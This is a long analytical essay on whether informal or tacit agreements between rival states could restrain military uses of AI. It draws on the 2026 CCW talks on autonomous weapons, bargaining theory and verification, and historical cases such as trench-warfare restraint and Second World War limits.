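# Informal and Tacit Agreements as a Route to Restraint in Military AI

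## Kinds of restraint between rivals, and why military AI raises the question

Rival states sometimes limit dangerous military behaviour without a ratified treaty or inspectors. In a tacit agreement, each side holds back because it expects the other to, and nobody states or signs anything. An informal agreement is explicit, whether spoken or written, but is not a ratified treaty. Governments used both throughout the Cold War. The same methods might now apply to military AI, which ranges from intelligence analysis and targeting advice to weapons and vehicles that act on their own. Diplomats have discussed formal rules for autonomous weapons, one part of that field, since 2014 but do not yet have a treaty.

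### The formal route after November 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its software takes in data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, identifies a target and fires, and no operator approves or reviews the shot (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The main forum for talks on such weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols, each on one class of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

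From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on what diplomats called a "set of elements of an instrument". Their 2023 mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), left the instrument's legal nature open. The group made progress on substance. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the March 2026 draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which lets the required degree of human involvement vary with the setting. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, welcomed the elements as a record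 of where states had converged.

States disagreed over legal force at the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, but on 21 November the delegates settled on a compromise. Jurist reported that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because drafting an instrument goes further than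 listing its elements, but no state has promised to be bound by the draft.

The United States and Russia both resisted a treaty. The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, while Russia held up the first day of talks by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). In August both governments had argued that existing law was sufficient, The Irish Times (2026) reported. Russia repeated the argument in November and, as Jurist noted, cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The American position leaves more room for an informal agreement because it accepts that written norms specific to these weapons could be worth having and objects only to making them legally binding.

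How many states want a treaty depends on the question.

- By September, 76 states had backed a move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).
- Midway through the review conference the count stood at 98. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* has all of them in support; Jurist described the same 98 more loosely, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.
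- Worldwide, 130 countries favour a binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one, among them the United States, Russia and Israel. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, took these figures from the campaign as well.

Most of these numbers are based on monitoring by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants the treaty. Even so, there is no serious dispute that a large majority supports binding rules.

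That majority can get around the veto. Under Article 8 of the Convention, more than half the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol without waiting for consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments of this option in August, and on the September count 70 parties already backed negotiations. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it. A text that the United States and Russia refuse to join might shape opinion and put pressure on suppliers, but it would place no legal duty on two of the largest military powers. Any limit on their conduct in the next few years will probably have to come from something less formal than a treaty.

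### From unspoken limits to inspected treaties

Arrangements for restraint between rivals range from unspoken limits to ratified treaties with inspectors. During the Korean War, for example, American aircraft largely avoided attacking air bases in Manchuria, and communist air forces largely avoided attacking American bases in South Korea and Japan, although neither side had signed an agreement to do so.

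Reciprocal unilateral measures are somewhat more formal. In these, a state announces a limit on itself, hoping or expecting that its rival will match it. In September 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and within days Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps.

Leaders can also reach an understanding, orally or in a published statement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

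The next kind of restraint is the signed executive agreement without inspection. In American practice, the president can conclude such an agreement without the Senate's consent, and it creates an obligation between governments. Two of the best-known Cold War arrangements are of this kind: the 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the 1972 US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA), which set rules for warships and military aircraft that met at sea. Neither was tacit, since officials negotiated, wrote down and signed both. They were informal only in that they were not ratified treaties and had no inspection regime.

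The most formal kind of restraint is a ratified and verified treaty. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories to check compliance.

### Whether a rule is stated, whether it binds, and whether anyone can check

The kinds of restraint in this range differ in three ways: whether the parties have stated the rule, whether it is legally binding, and whether one side can check that the other complies. Because these properties vary separately, the range is not a scale from least to most reliable.

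States can check a rival's conduct in two ways. Verification uses agreed procedures, such as inspections or data exchanges. National observation relies on a state's own sensors, crews and intelligence, without the rival's help. An arrangement with no verification may still be easy to check if the conduct takes place in plain view.

| Arrangement | Stated? | Legally binding? | How a rival could check |
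|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing of rear air bases, Korean War | No | No | National observation: a raid is obvious to its victim |
| Nuclear pledges of 1991 | Yes, separately | No | National observation, with gaps |
| Vienna Document on military exercises, 1990 and later versions | Yes | No | Agreed notifications and inspections |
| 1963 hotline | Yes | Yes | Each end knows whether the line works |
| INCSEA, 1972 | Yes | Yes | National observation: crews see each other's manoeuvres |
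| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Yes, by ratification | No inspections, and laboratories are hard to observe |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes, by ratification | Inspections and data exchange |

A legally binding agreement is not always easier to verify than a political commitment. The Vienna Document is a political commitment with no legal force, yet it gave the European and North American states that adopted it a right to inspect one another's military activities. The Biological Weapons Convention is a ratified treaty, but it has no inspectors and gave other governments no means of seeing into Soviet laboratories. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

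Stating a rule settles what counts as a breach, but it also obliges a government to defend the bargain in public. Legal force brings in domestic procedure and usually terms for withdrawal, and it makes cheating more damaging diplomatically. Verification determines whether a state that keeps its side will find out in time that its rival has not. The dispute in Geneva was almost entirely about legal force. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons would not solve the verification problem, since none of the CCW's existing protocols has an inspection regime. States would also need to check whether a person approved a particular attack, and that approval happens inside a computer or a command post.

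### What restraint in military AI would have to cover

The Geneva mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Armed forces use AI, or could use it, in at least four other ways that might call for restraint, and each poses different problems.

Targeting advice is the military use of AI closest to autonomous weapons. Software sorts imagery, intercepted communications and other data and proposes what to strike. Because a person gives the order, the system is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has only seconds to look at the suggestion. Stop Killer Robots began with autonomous weapons alone and still mainly seeks a treaty on them, but it now also works on AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems.

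The use of autonomous weapons is still at an early stage. NPR reported that semi-autonomous drones under remote human control are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Activists told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but not yet on a wide scale. If so, a limit agreed soon would require states to forgo weapons that most of them do not yet rely on, which is usually easier than giving up weapons they already rely on.

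Uncrewed systems are aircraft, ships, submarines or ground vehicles with no one aboard, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. Many carry no weapons. The worry is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident, misreading or unintended effects. A patrol boat captain who meets an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard it to hail, and may not know whether a strange manoeuvre is a threat, a fault or the result of a lost signal.

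Rivals would find it even harder to reach an understanding on cyber operations. AI can help attackers find and exploit software flaws, the attackers work in secret, and a victim may need months to establish who broke in. The last area is nuclear command, which covers the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders would learn of an attack and order a response. AI might filter warning data, advise on options or, at the extreme, take part in a launch decision. An understanding is easier to reach here because few states and few people are involved, but these systems are among the most closely guarded that any state has.

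Across all five uses, a limit on possessing a capability differs from a limit on using it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but did not restrict stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession only in 1993, and it needed an inspectorate to do so. Current proposals on autonomous weapons mix the two kinds of limit. Edwards reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", which covers both what a state builds and how it uses it.

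Without inspectors, limits on possession look unpromising for AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't count copies of a trained model, which is a file that anyone holding it can duplicate. The same model may also be used both to plan deliveries and to propose targets. A drone that needs a pilot today may be able to attack on its own after a software update, while looking exactly the same. The technology is also spreading well beyond the great powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to build, including for criminal groups.

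Some limits on use are easier to observe than limits on possession. A rival's radar can show how close an uncrewed aircraft came to a ship, or whether it crossed a line on the map. A rule requiring human control, in the sense that a person must approve each attack, also limits use, but compliance is nearly as hard to observe as compliance with a ban on possession, because a strike looks the same on radar whether or not a person approved it.

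### Judging past cases

Supporters of informal restraint tend to cite cases where it worked, and sceptics cite cases where it collapsed. A case is useful evidence for military AI only if we know what behaviour the arrangement limited, whether that behaviour changed, and whether the arrangement caused the change.

Asking what behaviour each agreement limited helps avoid giving a famous example too much weight. The Washington–Moscow hotline, for instance, did not limit any behaviour. It is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce misunderstanding rather than cut weapons, so its record can show only whether messages got through and helped.

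Historians need a baseline to judge whether a rule changed behaviour. For near-collisions at sea, they can count the reports filed before and after the rule. They have no such record of attacks that nobody launched, so a claim of restraint has to start from evidence that the attack was possible and that someone considered it.

The hardest thing to establish is why a state held back. The 1971 Seabed Treaty forbade nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and no party is known to have put any there. But neither superpower had done so before the treaty, so their compliance may reflect a lack of interest. High cost, missing capability or a general thaw in relations could also explain restraint. Fear of retaliation is harder to classify. When a state holds back because its rival would answer in kind, that fear may be what sustains a tacit agreement. A state that fears a general war, however, might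 have held back whatever its rival was doing.

Two states have a tacit agreement not to use a weapon only if each holds back because the other does. From outside, two states that each find the weapon useless would look the same. Better evidence than the restraint itself comes from records in which leaders give the other side's restraint as their reason, from what one side did after the other broke the limit, and from how the states behaved in similar matters that the arrangement did not cover. American archives on the Cold War are far more open than Soviet or Chinese ones, so for many cases historians know one side's motives well and have to infer the other's.

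## What bargaining theory says about restraint without inspection

Rivals who want to limit a weapon without negotiating have to arrive at the same limit, and then each needs a reason to keep it. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied both problems with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The models represent governments crudely, but they are useful mainly because they give exact answers to questions that historical argument tends to leave vague, such as how soon a state has to notice cheating.

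### Limits that both sides can find

The economist Thomas Schelling examined how parties choose a limit in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). He started with people who want the same thing. A couple who lose each other in a department store, without having agreed where to meet, will often find each other anyway. Each looks for a place so obvious that both will think of it and know that the other has. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome that parties converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

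Schelling tried puzzles of this sort on a few dozen people, a sample he admitted was unscientific. When he asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City with nothing arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. Focal points also worked when the players' interests clashed. In one puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much ground as possible, but both did badly if their chosen lines overlapped or left a gap. Twenty-eight players drew their line along the river on the map, while the 15 who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. A commander on the poorer side of the river had no better choice, because no other line would have occurred to both commanders.

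The same reasoning applies to poison gas, which the main belligerents in Europe did not use against each other in battle during the Second World War. "No gas" is a limit of kind, while "some gas" is a limit of degree, and enemies could hardly settle without talking how much was allowed, against whom, delivered by what, and with or without warning. Schelling accepted that several such rules might have been more impartial than a complete ban. But a state that used a little gas, intending to follow one of these rules, could not have shown its enemy which one, and the enemy might well have concluded that there was no limit at all.

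Limits of degree are also hard to defend once a state starts to give way. Schelling observed that a negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and stop there, but one who retreats to 49% will seem likely to keep retreating. In Korea, both sides could see the line between atomic weapons and all others, whereas a cap on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to agree on without communicating. The United States likewise gave French forces in Indochina only equipment. If it had sent some troops, it would have had no convincing way to show how many more might follow.

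By this test, the Geneva draft's phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" describes a limit of degree. Negotiators can spell out in a text what it requires, but two states that relied on watching each other could not. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is closer to a limit of kind, although AI that only advises would make that limit less clear.

Schelling wanted adversaries to keep channels open and get some practice with mediators before a war, and he thought that small bargains could build the trust needed for large ones. For example, if two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, whoever pays first risks the whole sum. If they divide their gifts into many small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

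### How patient a state has to be

States that find a limit still need a reason to keep it. Political scientists often model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two states chooses between holding back and arming. The illustrative numbers below are the payoffs to the state whose choice appears on the left.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
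| State arms | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the states meet only once, each does better by arming whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other arms. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Repetition can change this, because a state can retaliate later if its rival cheats. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of reconnaissance satellites. Each side might leave the other's satellites alone on the unspoken understanding that attacking them would bring an attack on its own.

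How well the threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future. Let a payoff in the next round be worth d times the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the rivalry will end. Suppose also that each state holds back until the other arms, and from then on arms for ever. The two choices are then worth:

- Holding back throughout: R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)
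- Arming now: T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Suppose a state earns R in each round while both sides hold back, but T in the round it cheats and P in every round after that. If it values each round at d times the one before, holding back is at least as good as cheating when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a state that values the next round at least half as much as the present one gains nothing by cheating.

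This result assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. The earlier result is the case k = 1. The last column of the table shows the average length of a rivalry if d is only the chance of another round.

| Rounds before retaliation (k) | Lowest d that sustains restraint | Average length of the rivalry, in rounds |
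|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 |

A payoff that arrives when retaliation starts must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. Leaders who look only a year or two ahead could sustain a limit if violations show within days, but they would have trouble with one that a rival could break in secret for a decade. A more tempting weapon makes restraint harder to sustain. If the payoff from arming alone were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75 with immediate detection and to 0.97 with a delay of ten rounds.

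Inspectors can shorten the delay, but so can anything else that exposes the conduct. Nothing in the condition requires a signed text.

### False alarms and the price of forgiveness

The weakness of permanent retaliation is that one mistake ends restraint for good. If there is a 5% chance in each round that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the chance that restraint survives 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. These errors hardly affect the incentive to comply, since they raise the required discount factor only from 0.50 to 0.53. So two states could both have good reason to keep the limit, and both keep it, but restraint would still probably end within 20 rounds.

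A state can forgive by retaliating for a fixed number of rounds and then returning to restraint. If retaliation lasts two rounds and false alarms come at the same 5% rate, the two sides hold back in about 91% of rounds, because they average 20 rounds of restraint between retaliations. But this milder punishment deters only more patient states, with the required discount factor rising to 0.67. Retaliating for a single round would never be enough with these payoffs, because the cheater would gain 2 now and lose 2 later, when payoffs are worth less to it.

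Alternatively, a state can wait for more evidence by ignoring a single alarm and retaliating only after two in a row. This raises the chance that restraint lasts 20 rounds from 36% to about 96%. However, a rival that works out the rule can cheat every other round without triggering retaliation. The cheater then averages a payoff of 4 per round, and the other state averages 1.5. Whenever a rival can predict a forgiving rule, it also knows how much cheating the state will tolerate.

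In experiments reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that errors made participants cooperate less with a partner who strictly copied their last move, and that generosity lessened this effect.

All these calculations assume that the two sides agree about what happened. *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that most formal theories of cooperation assume this too, usually without stating it. If each state believes it is innocent, each will see the other's retaliation as a new attack and think it is the one owed an apology. Limited retaliation therefore works much better if a state can tell its rival what it is retaliating for and when it will stop.

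Forgiveness also has a political drawback. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that never entered into force, partly supports this complaint. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) recounts that the Reagan administration said from 1981 that it "would not undercut" the treaty if Moscow did the same. It then accused the Soviet Union of violations, and Moscow made accusations of its own. Reagan still renewed the commitment in June 1985, while reserving the right to respond proportionately to a new Soviet missile.

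That was sensible patience if the violations mattered little militarily, and the indulgence that NIPP describes if they mattered a lot. The model cannot show how much they mattered. Governments should have one less reason to overlook violations of a purely tacit agreement, because they have no negotiating process to protect. But a government that has never announced a limit may find it easier to ignore a breach.

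### When each side misreads the other's moves

Real arms programmes are more ambiguous than the simple model, in which a state sees either cheating or compliance. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as trying to change a rival's policy through one's own behaviour rather than through diplomatic exchanges. They tested it by simulating an arms race in which each state begins by building at the rate that suits it best.

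State A may then make a cooperative gesture, such as slowing its build-up, without knowing how State B will respond. B might match A's last change, respond cautiously with a smaller gesture, or keep building regardless of what A does. The gesture can benefit A if B reciprocates but is wasted if B would keep building anyway, so A's best strategy depends on how likely it thinks each response is.

Downs and Rocke also built into their model a bias in how a state perceives its rival. They wrote that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would be "historically naive". By their estimate, ordinary misperception is nearly enough to make tacit bargaining fail.

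A simple calculation, separate from their simulation, shows how this can happen. Suppose each state sees the other's increases as a fifth larger than they are and its cuts as a fifth smaller, and matches what it sees. An increase of 10 then leads to increases of 12, 14.4 and 17.3, while a cut of 10 leads to cuts of 8, 6.4 and 5.1. The increases keep growing and the cuts shrink toward zero, even though each government believes it is only matching the other.

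Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later argued that each side took the other's arms purchases before 1914 as hostile, which intensified the arms race and helped form rival alliances (cited in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, 2025). Grey had his own conduct to defend, but he describes the same mechanism as the arithmetic.

Better intelligence would solve only part of the problem. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) distinguish deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Even if a radar operator records exactly what a rival's aircraft did, analysts may not know what it meant or whether anyone in the rival's government ordered it. The last question would be harder to answer if the aircraft chose its own manoeuvres, since even its owner might not know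 why it turned.

### Whether defence looks like defence

Misreading is most dangerous when a state fears that it could not survive a mistake. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why even states that want only to keep what they have may arm against each other. The dilemma is that the steps that protect one state often make another less safe. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

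Jervis put most weight on how badly a state fares if it is exploited, which is the 0 in the payoff table. That payoff does not appear in the condition for permanent retaliation because the calculation assumes the rival will begin by holding back, but it matters as soon as a state doubts that assumption.

If the rival will either reciprocate or always arm, and d is 0.9, then with the original payoffs a state should risk holding back if it sees at least a 6% chance that the rival will reciprocate. If the payoff from being exploited were −50 instead of 0, because a surprise attack might cripple the country, the state would need to see at least a 76% chance. States that could withstand being cheated can wait for clearer evidence before arming, which alarms their neighbours less.

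Doubt about a rival's intentions can also create further doubt. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that almost certainly both prefer mutual restraint, although each would arm if it expected the other to. Because there is a small chance that either state would always rather arm, each must consider that its rival may be such a state, or may be arming out of the same fear.

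Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on geography and technology. It is less severe when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals something about its plans. The danger is greatest when whoever attacks first has a strong advantage and defensive forces look the same as offensive ones.

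Much military AI is not visibly offensive or defensive, because the same software can serve either purpose. Where a machine operates may be a better clue, since a patrol near its own coast looks more defensive than the same patrol near another country's.

### Why governments choose informal agreements, and what they give up

Silence leaves much room for error, but states can tell each other what they intend, and they often do so without a treaty. Lipson calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and says they appeal to governments because they can be concluded quickly and quietly, without ratification or a conspicuous public pledge, and changed or abandoned more easily later. They can also address major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used an informal agreement to end the Cuban missile crisis.

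The features that make these agreements convenient also make them weaker. A state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, which makes its promise more credible. Informal promises are less visible and more ambiguous. A state has less reason to rely on a promise when it knows its partner can leave with few consequences, and secrecy reduces the number of outsiders who could object to a breach.

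Tacit agreements and many oral ones also leave violations undefined. Lipson's example is American and Israeli intelligence, which share information and also spy on each other. Both sides expected some spying. They made informal accords to clarify what was out of bounds, beginning with a secret agreement in 1951, but some limits remained ambiguous.

Written agreements can also be unclear. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was supposed to set out how the superpowers would conduct their relations. It was so vague that the political scientist Alexander George, whom Lipson cites, called it "a pseudoagreement". It also wrongly implied that the United States accepted the Soviet view of how the two could compete in other regions. A government that signs such a text may later accuse its rival of breaking a promise the rival never thought it had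 made.

### When inspection makes a state less safe

States often refuse inspections, even though these could help them detect cheating sooner and avoid false alarms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that an inspector who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough for the inspecting state to trust the deal, but not so much that the inspected state cannot safely accept it.

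Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches. What they call a closed deal relies on national observation alone, while an open deal adds verification. With the symbols changed to avoid clashes with those above, a closed deal is possible only if

d[q + m(1 − q)]B ≥ dqG − c

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs c and succeeds in a given period with probability q, and G is how much better off a newly armed cheater would be than a punished one. The left side is the deterrent. B is the value the deal creates, and the cheater loses its share of B if the programme succeeds and so becomes known, or if it has not yet succeeded but the rival detects it, which happens with probability m. Deterring cheating therefore takes better intelligence when programmes are faster or weapons more decisive. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and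 easy to tell from civilian vessels, with cyber weapons, which are neither large nor easy to tell from civilian technology.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this condition well. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. The powers limited large warships without inspectors, but they could not do the same for armies and aircraft, because countries could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert civilian factories to war production. Inspections could have addressed this problem, but Britain opposed them, partly because inspectors would have discovered how depleted its military stocks were.

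In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. The security office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes and had no banned weapons left, but it kept obstructing visits to the palaces and the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

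Sometimes negotiators can make inspection less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, but then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty became possible after both governments judged a narrower scheme safe. That scheme included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

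Nobody has an equally simple sensor for military software. An inspector who examined a targeting program closely enough to confirm its limits might also learn how to deceive it. Almost all technology also has civilian uses, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine in *Dual Use Deception*.

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely in period and type of weapon, which strengthens their argument, but there are only a handful. Officials may also cite military secrets when they oppose a deal for other reasons. In her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026, summarised by New Books Network), Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger part and argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The original theory also concerns arms build-ups, so it offers less reason for pessimism about rules of conduct in shared spaces such as the high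 seas, where a state can watch its rival without entering its bases.

### What the theory leaves open

States may not adopt a limit even if it could last. In the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, mutual restraint is stable, but so is permanent arming by both sides, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. The model does not determine which will occur. A focal point may help states settle on restraint, but Schelling wrote that his analysis showed where to look for the terms of an agreement and did not measure the chance of reaching one.

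Having to choose among possible deals can delay agreement. Fearon argues that states have to bargain over terms before they can enforce any, and that caring about the future (a high discount factor) makes the bargaining harder. If a deal will last for decades, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. A high discount factor can therefore delay restraint, even though it also makes restraint stable.

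States may not even consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. It compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but left out the possibility that neither would.

For a long time, there was little evidence for these theories. Koremenos (2011) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested what Downs and Rocke or Lipson had proposed about informal cooperation. Claims about payoffs are hard to test because nobody can observe payoffs directly, and Fearon notes that assigning preferences to states is difficult and controversial. Claims about focal points are hard to test because, after the event, a historian can nearly always find something distinctive about the line where two armies stopped. The idea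 explains more when the parties passed over other plausible lines.

Even so, the theory makes several predictions that historical cases could contradict:

- Unspoken limits that last should be limits of kind, such as a border, a class of weapon or a type of target. A quota that two enemies kept to in silence would count against Schelling.
- Restraint should last longer where the victim of a violation notices it quickly. It should be weakest in secret programmes, even if the parties have signed a treaty.
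- Where accidents and misreadings are common, lasting arrangements should include some way to ask for an explanation or to retaliate within limits. If many survived without either, the 36% calculation would be too pessimistic about real governments.
- If restraint depends on reciprocity, a clear breach should eventually bring a response in kind. A state that continues to hold back for years after such a breach probably had reasons of its own.
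- States that could survive being cheated should be readier to move first, and should cut first the weapons they could most easily do without.
- Rivals who refuse inspectors should be able to limit only what they can observe for themselves. They should admit inspectors mainly where a visit would reveal little beyond compliance.

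## Unspoken limits in wartime

War is a hard test for these predictions because enemies are already trying to hurt each other and have few safe ways to talk. Even so, they have sometimes spared certain targets or left certain weapons unused with little or no negotiation.

### Live and let live on the Western Front

Between the major battles of the First World War, infantry on many stretches of the Western Front took care not to kill the men opposite. Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) reconstructed the practice from diaries, letters and memoirs, with material from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) used this work to argue that the opposing units were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Battalions of about a thousand men faced each other across 100 to 400 yards. Shooting to kill was always tempting, because it weakened a unit that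 might soon attack. But both sides preferred quiet to an even exchange of casualties, and they stayed opposite each other long enough to punish a breach.

Quiet periods often began by chance. Both armies fetched their rations after dark at about the same hour, and after a few uneventful nights the carrying parties grew careless. Heavy rain could also stop the fighting, and sometimes it did not resume when the weather cleared. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting, but commanders easily suppressed these with courts martial, so the restraint that lasted was mostly unspoken.

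Soldiers signalled restraint by firing punctually and harmlessly. One German described a British "evening gun" that hit the same spot at seven every night, so reliably that men crawled out to watch the shell burst. Such fire convinced headquarters that the battery was doing its job, but it also showed the enemy where and when it was safe to walk. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, to show that they could shoot accurately and were holding back by choice.

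Each side retaliated heavily for a real attack. A British officer wrote that his men avoided firing rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Axelrod suggests that such exchanges usually died down because many shots missed and the side that started the exchange did not try to outdo the reply. Soldiers could also explain a mistake. When a German salvo landed as British and Saxon troops stood in the open, a Saxon climbed onto his parapet, apologized and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

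The generals ended the system without quite meaning to. They wanted constant aggression but could not tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. Raids, in which ten to two hundred men attacked an enemy trench, were much harder to fake because the men returned with prisoners or casualties that showed headquarters the raid had taken place. After a raid, neither side knew when or where retaliation would come. British commanders began raiding partly to show the French that they were doing their share. Restraint between the battalions had lasted only while their superiors could not monitor it.

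It is unclear how much of the quiet came from reciprocity. A soldier who raises his head to fire takes a risk, so tired or frightened men might have held back whatever the enemy did, and in that case there was no dilemma to solve. The three-for-one replies point to reciprocity, as does one soldier's remark that if the British shelled the German ration wagons, they would only lose their own rations. But diaries cannot show how often soldiers acted from each motive.

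### Three limits on Britain and Germany

Between the world wars, governments tried to limit three methods of fighting that the public considered especially inhumane. The 1936 London Protocol barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of those aboard. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited gas, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges in 1939 not to use it first. No treaty covered bombing, but the two governments agreed at the start of the war to spare undefended cities and civilians. These limits were all explicit, but nobody could enforce them once the fighting began, and much depended on how each side chose to treat an apparent breach.

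Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, compares what happened to the three and attributes the differences to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He argues that a service will treat an accident as a provocation if the forbidden method suits those beliefs, and play it down otherwise.

The limit on submarines failed first. Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States, and his submarines sailed with strict orders to obey the rules. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the captain of U-30 torpedoed the liner Athenia, and 112 people died. He said he took it for an armed ship because it was zigzagging without lights, but Legro reports that neither was true. Britain called the sinking deliberate and responded with defensive measures, some of which broke at least the spirit of the rules.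 German submariners cited those measures when they asked for the restrictions to be lifted, and by October they were largely attacking British shipping without restriction. Britain also dropped its restrictions on submarine attacks in the spring of 1940.

British submariners behaved differently at first. In December 1939 the submarine Salmon had the German liner Bremen within easy range, but surfaced and ordered it to stop for a search, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. Legro attributes the contrast to training. The German submarine service had prepared to attack trade, whereas the Royal Navy thought submarines were for scouting and attacking warships.

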